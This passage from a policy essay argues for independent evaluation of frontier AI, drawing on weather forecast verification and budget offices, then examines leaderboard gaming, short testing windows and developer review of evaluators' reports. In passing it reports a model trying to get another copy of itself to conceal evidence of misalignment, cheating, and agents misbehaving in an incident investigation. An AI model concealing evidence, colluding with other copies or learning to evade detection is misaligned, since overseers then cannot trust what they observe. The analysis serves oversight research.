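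Under the proposal, governments would test only what an ordinary customer can buy. Whittlestone and Clark say they don't want governments to have privileged access to companies' intellectual property. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have had to grant such access.) Customer access was enough for the harms they discussed in 2021, such as biased facial recognition and deepfakes, but it now looks too narrow. An agency with only that access would miss the same problems as the outside testers in the previous section.

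Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement bodies that served narrow commercial interests. Their prediction looks about half right. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but METR takes no money from AI companies, and ARC Prize doesn't let its sponsors delay results.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from measuring AI to forecasting it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence primarily as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They find that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known, too few benchmarks that resist gaming, and no independent validation of its influential models. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of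 the organisations whose futures they predict, and that AI capabilities be continually evaluated outside the leading laboratories.

This is sensible, because a developer's forecast of its own progress can also be a message to investors, regulators and rivals. Sarma and colleagues add two practical requirements. Evaluators have to keep writing new tests and hold some of them back, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. They also have to report more than once a year, because annual assessments will arrive too late to be much use if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

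The review doesn't recommend a single agency, however. It would spread validation across universities, civil society, government and international partnerships, so that the work can continue if any one of them runs into trouble. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of the review, while human researchers directed and checked the work. That is an odd way to write a report that recommends independence from AI developers, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

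### How a weather centre checks a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that forecasts the weather for the whole world. It routinely checks those forecasts in several steps, most of them simple.

On Monday the centre combines measurements from satellites, weather stations and balloons with a recent model forecast to produce an "analysis", its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The model starts from the analysis and calculates how the weather will develop. The centre issues the forecast and stores it, so nobody can later revise Monday's prediction for Thursday. It also runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions and model settings, to see how uncertain the outlook is.

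When the observations arrive on Thursday, the centre compares them with the stored forecast. A standard score is the root mean square error. Suppose that on four days the forecast temperature for a city was 2 degrees too warm, exactly right, 1 degree too cold and 3 degrees too warm. Squaring the errors gives 4, 0, 1 and 9, which makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The average of the squares is 3.5, and its square root is about 1.9 degrees.

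Another common score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well a forecast predicts departures from normal weather, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting that July will be warm. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead it can forecast before this score falls below 80%.

Scores are comparable only if everyone calculates them in the same way. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, sets detailed procedures in a manual. National and international centres calculate the standard scores for their own forecasts and send them to a lead centre, which publishes consistent comparisons. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the WMO approved this arrangement in 2011. It is meant to help forecasters who use the centres' products and to help the centres improve them. The WMO also requires centres to describe their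 systems. *World Meteorological Centre Exeter*, a page from the Met Office, the British weather service, links to the required technical information and the verification statistics.

### Reforecasts and fixed references

The forecasts in the four-day example were on average 1 degree too warm, which might be a standing error in the model or just chance. If it is a standing error, the centre can subtract a degree from every forecast. The four errors then become 1, −1, −2 and 2 degrees, and the root mean square error falls from about 1.9 to about 1.6. But if it was chance, the correction will make future forecasts worse.

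Four days can't settle this, and even a year of live forecasts may not, because ECMWF keeps changing its model. The centre therefore produces reforecasts for past dates. Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re‑forecasts proves beneficial*, explain that these reforecasts also help the centre track its skill from year to year. It already knows what weather followed, so it can see how today's model would have performed over many years.

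ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes how the centre runs its model for past dates to establish what weather the model typically predicts. For each of the last 20 years, the centre runs nine of these reforecasts from dates in the same five-week period, and each consists of 11 slightly different forecasts. This produces 20 × 9 × 11 = 1,980 values for every place, time of year and forecast range. Forecasters can then tell whether a prediction of strong wind is unusual or one the model often makes. Before 2015 the centre used 500 values, and sampling errors affected the results more. The centre warns in its guidance that live forecasts from a single system are far too few to show the system's true performance.

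A centre also needs to know whether its scores improved because the model got better or because the weather was easier to predict. ECMWF compares its current forecasts with reference forecasts based on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with a fixed, older version of its model. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error in predicting a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead had fallen to slightly below 150 km, the lowest yet, but that the error relative to ERA5 had hardly changed for several years. Haiden and colleagues therefore attribute the record partly to a more predictable season and only partly to upgrades, so the 150 km figure alone would overstate how much the new model had improved.

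### NOAA's archive of AI forecasts

Several companies have trained AI models that forecast the weather by learning from decades of past weather instead of calculating with physical equations. When these models appeared, meteorologists who wanted to test them had little access to their output, and many lacked the computers to run them. Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction*, responded by building a public archive of reforecasts, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) distributes.

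The archive holds 10-day forecasts from three models. The forecasts start twice a day and give the weather every six hours. Radford and colleagues ran each model from both American and European estimates of the starting conditions, because a model trained on one centre's data might do worse with another's.

| Model | Years used for training | Years used for tuning or validation | Archive begins |
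|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet v2-small | 1979–2015 | 2016–2017 | October 2020 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | 2019 | October 2020 |
| GraphCast Operational | 1979–2017 | 2016–2021 | January 2022 |

The start dates matter because a model may do unusually well on weather that was in its training data. GraphCast's developers had tuned the operational version on data up to 2021, so Radford and colleagues began its archive in 2022. AI evaluators have the same problem when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, but they often don't know what that data contained.

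New forecasts join the archive as the models produce them, and NOAA's *AI Weather Prediction (AIWP) Model Reforecasts* places no restrictions on their use. A student with an ordinary laptop can therefore check how GraphCast handled a particular hurricane without asking Google. Radford and colleagues admit that choosing which models to add is inherently subjective. They set no minimum level of performance, but they prefer new methods and models that don't need too much memory. They do insist on open access, because otherwise they couldn't run the model at all. A similar archive of leading chatbots would have to leave out most of the important ones unless their developers cooperated or the law required them to. (A later section examines how such an archive might work.)

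### Weather centres score their own models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is a poor example of separation because it builds a forecasting model, scores that model and runs the World Meteorological Organization lead centre that compares the model with its rivals. The equivalent in AI would be OpenAI running the exchange through which developers compared their safety scores, and few people would call that exchange independent.

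Yet ECMWF's annual evaluation is much more candid than most system cards. Haiden and colleagues, who produced it for the centre, report that other centres have partly taken the lead in forecasting surface weather, especially at short range. The German weather service often has slightly lower errors one day ahead, and ECMWF's ensemble seems weaker than some others at predicting rain over the first few days. They also say that the latest upgrade had the unwanted side effect of sometimes making individual ensemble members produce rather extreme weather. They show that AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, had overtaken the centre's main physical model by about a third of a day of forecast range.

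The centre's publicity is more flattering. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* emphasises the centre's growing lead in predicting the upper air, but it also mentions that a committee representing the member states had noted weaker results at the surface. The people who pay for the forecasts receive the evaluation every year, and many work for national weather services with the expertise to judge it.

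Weather centres work under conditions that make dishonesty difficult, though their staff may also be unusually honest. Every centre has to predict the same weather, and none can change what a thermometer in Madrid recorded. If a centre exaggerates the quality of its forecast for Thursday, that day's measurements will usually reveal it. Over a year, thousands of comparisons between forecasts and measurements accumulate, and a bad record becomes hard to explain away.

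Weather stations don't cover the whole planet, so centres often compare a forecast with a later analysis. But a centre's analysis depends partly on its own model and can share the model's mistakes. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, call scoring a centre against its own analysis "incestuous", and it can change how centres rank. When Haiden and colleagues scored tropical wind forecasts this way, ECMWF did not lead for lower-level winds at short range, but it had the smallest overall error when they used direct observations. This is partly because a centre with smoother analyses and forecasts can get a lower error when it scores one against the other.

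WP-MIP, the WMO project that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, deals with this by sharing analyses from five centres, so that researchers don't have to use the one that favours a particular model. It also collects two sets of forecasts. In one, all the models start from the same ECMWF analysis, which makes them easier to compare. In the other, each starts from its own centre's analysis, as it would in ordinary use. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra follow much the same logic.

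Comparison with rivals also disciplines forecasters. By the summer of 2026, the WP-MIP archive held 42 sets of forecasts, and eleven institutions had contributed, including the Chinese and American weather services and the Russian Academy of Sciences. All of them forecast from the same 122 starting dates in 2024, a year chosen to avoid the periods on which many AI models had trained. Contributors can add new forecasts, but nobody can alter the existing ones, so a centre can't replace an embarrassing result with a better one.

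ECMWF runs a forecasting contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which its own team competes. Since August 2025, teams have submitted forecasts for three and four weeks ahead, before the outcomes are known. ECMWF scores all of them by the same rules and publishes the rankings every week. A team led by Microsoft won the December 2025 to February 2026 round, and ECMWF announced that its own team had come third at three weeks and fourth at four weeks. All the submitted forecasts are in a public archive, so outsiders can repeat the scoring.

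These conditions don't arise just because the subject is weather. Commercial forecasters predict the same weather as ECMWF, but Eric Floehr complains in Meteorological Technology International that buyers can't compare their published accuracy, because each company chooses its own weather stations, measures of error and period. Floehr has an interest in saying this, since he founded ForecastWatch, which sells independent measurements of forecasts. Still, his complaint describes what one would expect from companies free to choose their own tests, and it suggests that comparing forecasters depends largely on common rules.

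### What AI evaluation lacks

AI developers have many rivals, and some would gladly expose a competitor's mistake. But they have no equivalent of the WMO's manual, and their results depend on harnesses, prompts and scoring rules that differ from company to company. Common rules are probably the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, because an agency could write them without a scientific breakthrough.

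A shared standard for checking results is harder to establish for AI than for weather. No instrument directly measures a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, so evaluators have to invent tasks that stand in for it, and two reasonable people may choose different ones. Unlike the weather, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Forecasts of rare outcomes are hard to check. A year of rain forecasts is enough to show roughly whether a weather centre is calibrated. But if a developer says there is a 1% chance that its model will help cause a catastrophe, and none happens, we learn almost nothing about whether the true chance was 1% or 10%. Predictions about less serious outcomes, such as how often a coding agent will delete something it shouldn't, are easier to check, but developers rarely publish them in advance.

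Weather forecasters are now encountering some of AI's problems. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports on a workshop where more than 200 experts discussed how to test the new models. Developers traditionally used scores to judge finished forecasts, but many now use the same scores to train the model. This can produce forecasts that score well but are unrealistically smooth. When the location of a violent storm is uncertain, a model can reduce its average error by predicting moderate rain over a wide area, but that forecast is much less useful to a person in the storm's path.

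Evaluating forecasts takes patience even when outcomes arrive daily. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that evaluations of AI weather models have covered only one or a few years at best and should be interpreted cautiously. If a year of global weather is a fairly small sample for some purposes, a developer should be very careful about what it infers from a few weeks of safety tests.

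### Budget offices and legal separation

Budget forecasters get feedback more slowly than weather forecasters, and governments have strong reasons to prefer good news. A finance minister who expects high growth can promise tax cuts without admitting she will have to borrow. Some countries have therefore taken responsibility for the official forecast away from the people who make the budget.

In the United States, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for a four-year term. The CBO projects the federal budget and estimates the cost of most bills that committees approve, but it doesn't recommend policies. The office is separate from the executive but still works for politicians in Congress, though they belong to different parties and rarely all want the same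 answer.

The United Kingdom's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over the official forecast from the Treasury in 2010, and Parliament established it in law the following year. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, can appoint the OBR's chair only with the consent of a parliamentary committee. The law gives the OBR a right to the government information it reasonably needs. It also forbids the OBR from examining the effects of alternative policies, which helps keep it out of party disputes.

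The OBR isn't fully independent in its operations. It has a small staff and relies heavily on tax and welfare officials, who run many of the detailed models. But its three-member committee takes responsibility for the forecast and can reject the officials' judgements. METR similarly relied on OpenAI's equipment when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. The large difference is that OpenAI could withhold approval of METR's report, while the Chancellor can't veto the OBR's.

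The law also requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. For years after the financial crisis, the OBR expected British productivity to recover more than it did. In its October 2017 review, it acknowledged the pattern and said it expected to reduce its assumption significantly, which it did the following month. The OBR had been too optimistic despite its independence, but it had to publish the mistake, and a Chancellor who would have preferred the old forecast couldn't keep it.

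An independent forecaster is also of limited use if the government can choose not to ask for a forecast. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without one from the OBR. Parliament later changed the law so that the OBR must assess major tax and spending measures even if the Treasury doesn't ask it to. An AI agency would need a similar rule, because otherwise a developer could avoid having a model evaluated by not submitting it.

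### How optimistic are official forecasts?

The best evidence that governments need this kind of help is Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), which examined official forecasts of economic growth and budget balances in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), gives the average errors for budget balances.

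| How far ahead | Average excess optimism about the budget balance |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP |

For a country with a $1 trillion economy, the three-year figure means the budget would turn out about $15 billion worse than the official forecast. An error of 0.2% is fairly harmless, but 1.5% can be the difference between a manageable deficit and a worrying one. The bias is smallest when someone will soon check the forecast, and it grows as that check gets further away. Uncertainty also grows with time, but uncertainty alone should produce errors in both directions.

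The euro countries had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to this research, the rule made the bias worse. Until the crisis of 2010, and sometimes even during it, most euro countries that broke the limit forecast every year that they would soon be back under it. It was easier for a government that missed the target to make its forecast more optimistic than to reduce its deficit.

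This should worry anyone who wants to control AI with capability thresholds, because developers' staff usually judge whether a model has crossed them. Experience with the euro suggests that a strict threshold can make a forecaster with a stake in the result less reliable, because more depends on the answer. The next section covers whether developers' results show such a bias, but a legislature that adds thresholds without changing who measures capabilities may be making a mistake.

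There is less evidence that separation helps. Frankel's main example is Chile, which in 2000 began to base its budget on estimates of long-run trends from panels of independent experts. The government uses these estimates to work out how much of a deficit is due to a temporary downturn and how much would remain in normal times. Frankel finds that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. The government ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002–2007, so it could spend more when the recession arrived.

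This is encouraging, but Chile is only one country. A government willing to bind itself this way may already be more prudent than most, and high copper prices made it easier for Chile to run surpluses. Frankel writes only that the new institutions "may have solved the problem". His 33-country results are better evidence of optimism bias among forecasters with a stake in the outcome than of any particular institution's ability to prevent it.

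### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation resembles budget forecasting more than weather forecasting in the ways that matter most, because outcomes come late or not at all and the developer has a large stake in the answer. ECMWF can responsibly score its own model because its forecasts can be checked against the weather within days. A developer assessing the risk of catastrophe has no such check, so the weather centres' success is a poor argument for letting it score its own models. For the same reason, a public agency should not build leading models of its own.

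Many of the weather centres' methods would still work. An agency could publish a manual for a standard set of tests, and developers could run them and submit the scores, as weather centres do. The agency would repeat a sample of the tests itself to discourage cheating. It would also have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

The agency could also keep a fixed reference, as ECMWF does with ERA5. Suppose the successor to Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, scores 20 points higher on this year's version of a hacking test than Heron did on last year's. The agency also gives this year's version to an old model whose weights it holds, and that model scores 15 points higher than it did on last year's. The old model hasn't changed, so most of the apparent progress probably came from an easier test or a better harness. Researchers could start doing this now with models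 whose weights anyone can download.

Scoring scales need similar care, and an AI agency could copy ForecastWatch's approach almost exactly. ForecastWatch bases its scale on forecasters' errors from 2021 to 2024 and doesn't adjust it each year. If it did, a company's score could fall even though its forecasts had improved, because its competitors had improved faster. When the scale becomes out of date, ForecastWatch plans to announce a new version and label old results with the version used to score them.

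Forecasting would be more experimental. Before Heron's successor finishes training, its developer and the agency could each file a forecast of the model's score on a hidden test and of the number of serious incidents in its first six months on sale. The agency would publish both forecasts alongside the results. After a few years the public would know whose forecasts deserved trust, and Sarma and colleagues would have some of the forecasts with known outcomes that they found were missing. Accurate forecasts of everyday incidents wouldn't prove that the agency could estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but repeated bad ones would be a reason to doubt that it could.

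An AI agency would need the budget offices' legal powers more than their scientific methods. A right to information like the OBR's would let it examine unreleased models and internal records, well beyond the customer's access Whittlestone and Clark proposed. A fixed trigger, such as the start of internal use, would prevent a developer from deciding when the examination begins. The agency should also have to review its own errors every year, and it might be wise to let someone else decide whether to release a model.

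A single agency with all these powers would lack the rivals that help keep ECMWF honest. If it wrote the test, held the only archive and published the only authoritative result, its mistakes could last for years. Sarma and colleagues are therefore probably right to want several institutions. The agency could hold the models and the records, while universities and non-profit evaluators could apply to repeat its tests and publish different conclusions. These outside groups would also be useful if the government pressed the agency to protect a national champion, a danger examined in a later section.

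## Whether control of access and release dates distorts findings

A public agency would take years to build, so it matters whether developers' control over testing distorts what evaluators find. Without lying, a developer could supply a flattering version of the model, allow too little time, withhold facts that would change how evaluators read a result, or restrict what evaluators publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers separately the model, the information and the time that evaluators receive, which is sensible because a developer can be generous with one and restrictive with another.

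There is plenty of evidence that developers set restrictive terms, but much less that those terms changed anyone's conclusions. The clearest measurement of a distortion comes from a popularity ranking rather than a safety test.

### Picking the best of 27 models

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models. Users were puzzled because Maverick seemed no better to them than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch suggested that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one the public could use.

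Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisation that runs it, Arena (formerly LMArena), converts the votes into scores using a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that scores 20 points higher than another should win about 53% of the votes when the two are compared.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that companies could test several unnamed variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI developer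 that competes on the leaderboard.

A company can gain from this practice even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose it enters 27 variants with a true score of 1,200 each. Each has received a limited number of votes, so its measured score is partly luck. If the standard error is 10 points, about two-thirds of the scores will fall between 1,190 and 1,210. A company that entered one variant would be as likely to score too low as too high, but this company publishes the highest of its 27 scores. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 1,220, which is 20 points above the true score.

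Each additional variant adds less than the one before. Under the same assumptions, the expected bonus is about 6 points for two variants, 8 for three, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

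LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes its best score takes advantage of that noise.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one place that ten variants add about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that twenty variants add about 50. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. LMArena says the original plot used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the real bonus at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That agrees with the calculation above if the standard error is about 5 points.

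LMArena adds that the bonus disappears as new votes arrive. If the released model collects as many new votes as it had in testing, and the site pools both sets, a 20-point bonus falls to about 10. If it collects nine times as many, the bonus falls to about 2. But a new model gets most of its publicity at launch, when the bonus is largest.

The organisers also think it is good for companies to find out which variant people prefer. That is fair when the variants really differ, and some of the gap between Cohere's two larger models may have been genuine. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much of Maverick's score was luck, because the other variants' scores are private.

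Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. It did neither, but it has made other changes. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in September of that year, a model that its developer tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" mark until it has collected enough new votes after release. The site also keeps a public list of models it has retired. (Singh and colleagues had found that it quietly dropped 205 models while officially listing 47.)

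Arena's April 2026 rules (Arena, 2026) address the problem that arose with Maverick. A company that wants its model listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical one, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but it can still test many private variants and withdraw any of them.

These changes are worthwhile. With the preliminary mark, readers at least know that a score may be lucky, whereas a limit of three variants would have left a bonus of about 8 points. Publishing every score would be even better, because readers could make the correction themselves.

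A developer would usually want a low score on a safety test for dangerous skills, so it would gain by submitting the variant that did worst. The company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could test ten checkpoints and send evaluators the one that looked least able to hack. Picking the lowest score would bias the result downward, just as picking the highest would bias it upward. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but an evaluator who receives one checkpoint can't tell how many the company considered.

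### A week to test a model

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the initial research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures deserve some caution, although most come with quotations from system cards or evaluators' reports.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
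|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
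| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of trying to break safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, covering two checkpoints |

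Developers don't disclose the access window for many models, so the windows in the table may not be typical. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says 20 are often necessary for a substantially new system. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before release, and every other window in the table is shorter.

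A short access window rules out the slower kinds of testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are surprising, staff move on to tests that need more manual work, which take another week or two. The most thorough assessments, which can include studies of how much a model helps real people, may take several weeks.

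On that schedule, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been enough only for automated tests, which the institute's staff describe as having low accuracy. The institute has probably become faster since then, so this may be too pessimistic. But because of the order of the tiers, an evaluator with little time can still discover that something looks wrong and have no time to find out what.

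Apollo Research had little time to test Opus 4.6 before its release. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, as Anthropic reported in its system card. Having no finding is better than having a falsely reassuring one, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's assessment.

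A rushed evaluator can also overstate a danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that she may not have time to rerun a test, fix a bug in it or design one that suits the new model. A short testing period therefore doesn't always favour the developer, and more time should reduce both overstated and understated dangers.

Longer windows take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Developers could let evaluators start earlier, but they would then be testing an unfinished model, as METR did with GPT-4.5. Developers could also let evaluators continue after release, when a finding could still lead the company to add safeguards, but some harm might already have been done. Nobody appears to have compared conclusions from short and long windows for the same model, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

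### What evaluators may learn

An evaluator with the right model and plenty of time may still misread her results if she doesn't know how the developer trained and used the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints without seeing a developer's live internal systems.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much can depend on such information. OpenAI supplied the versions and the harness guide described earlier. It also updated its answers to key questions from METR's risk questionnaire and told METR about misbehaviour during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

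METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But METR warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said that distinguishing this from a real improvement would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

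An evaluator's confidence may also depend on what the company tells her. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether METR's measurements could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in its results. This was probably the right reaction, and it would have been worse if OpenAI had refused to answer. Still, OpenAI openly influenced how strongly METR believed its own findings, with METR's encouragement.

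The rules give developers a lot of discretion. The EU's code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. As Charnock and colleagues interpret these terms, developers meet "best practice" by letting evaluators question the model and giving them minimal information, while "the state of the art" requires partial access to its internal workings and substantial information. They suggest the lower level for minor updates and models that pose little risk. But at present the developer usually decides whether an update is minor, and that decision has to be made before the evaluators arrive.

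Developers have good reasons not to disclose everything. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design to a competitor, though they also help evaluators measure its abilities more precisely. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most such risks with access controls, records of who opened which files, and confidentiality agreements. They acknowledge that some technical protections are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

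### What evaluators may say

OpenAI's communications staff, as well as its lawyers, reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had disclosed the same arrangement in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the review was not a special measure for one sensitive model.

Lawyers have a clear reason to check a report for trade secrets, but the role of the communications staff is harder to explain, since their job is to protect the company's reputation. Still, METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

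METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI didn't rewrite this report. It can't show how the veto affected METR before the review, when its staff were deciding what to investigate and how firmly to write about it. But METR did report the cheating and the attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and it disclosed OpenAI's legal power over the report.

Evaluators could test for distortion fairly easily by depositing a dated draft with a trusted outsider before the developer sees it. The outsider could later report whether the conclusions had changed, without publishing any secrets. This would catch changes made during the review, but not anything the evaluator had already decided to leave out.

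### Six days at OpenAI

The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident described how the terms they worked under affected the investigation. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, they say that METR took no payment. It did use about $400,000 worth of free credit to run OpenAI's models on the evidence.

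OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August to answer questions and fill gaps in the evidence, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they also had a second set of nearly 1,200, which partly overlapped with the first. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board.

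The two return visits gave the investigators more time and evidence, and they say both visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise their report. For example, they had thought a recurring label was the name of a project stage, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to two days, they would presumably have published a less accurate account. This is the best evidence here that access affects findings. OpenAI deserves credit for extending access, but it could also have refused to.

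The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the incident, within dates that OpenAI chose. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the other, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. The public could therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about how well OpenAI had managed them.

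According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, so that an investigation is thorough. At OpenAI, investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and saw records of most of the relevant activity, but they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

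They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and warned that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More days on site would have let people check more of it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

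They did, however, edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

This unusually candid admission is the closest thing to direct evidence that dependence on a developer can influence a report. OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone, because METR knew it would want access again. METR admits to changes of emphasis and tone, but there is no public evidence that it abandoned a conclusion. Readers should probably trust the facts in the report and be a little more cautious about how serious it makes them sound.

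### The October dismissals

Evaluators also learn by talking to a developer's employees. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October 2026. It said an internal investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). People familiar with the matter said this included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

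The three fired researchers give a different account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

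Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email inbox. She says she had once had access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

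OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the investigation had uncovered a serious breach that the three hadn't mentioned in their public letter. They also said they agreed with the letter's points about outside assessment and the need to keep models' behaviour open to monitoring.

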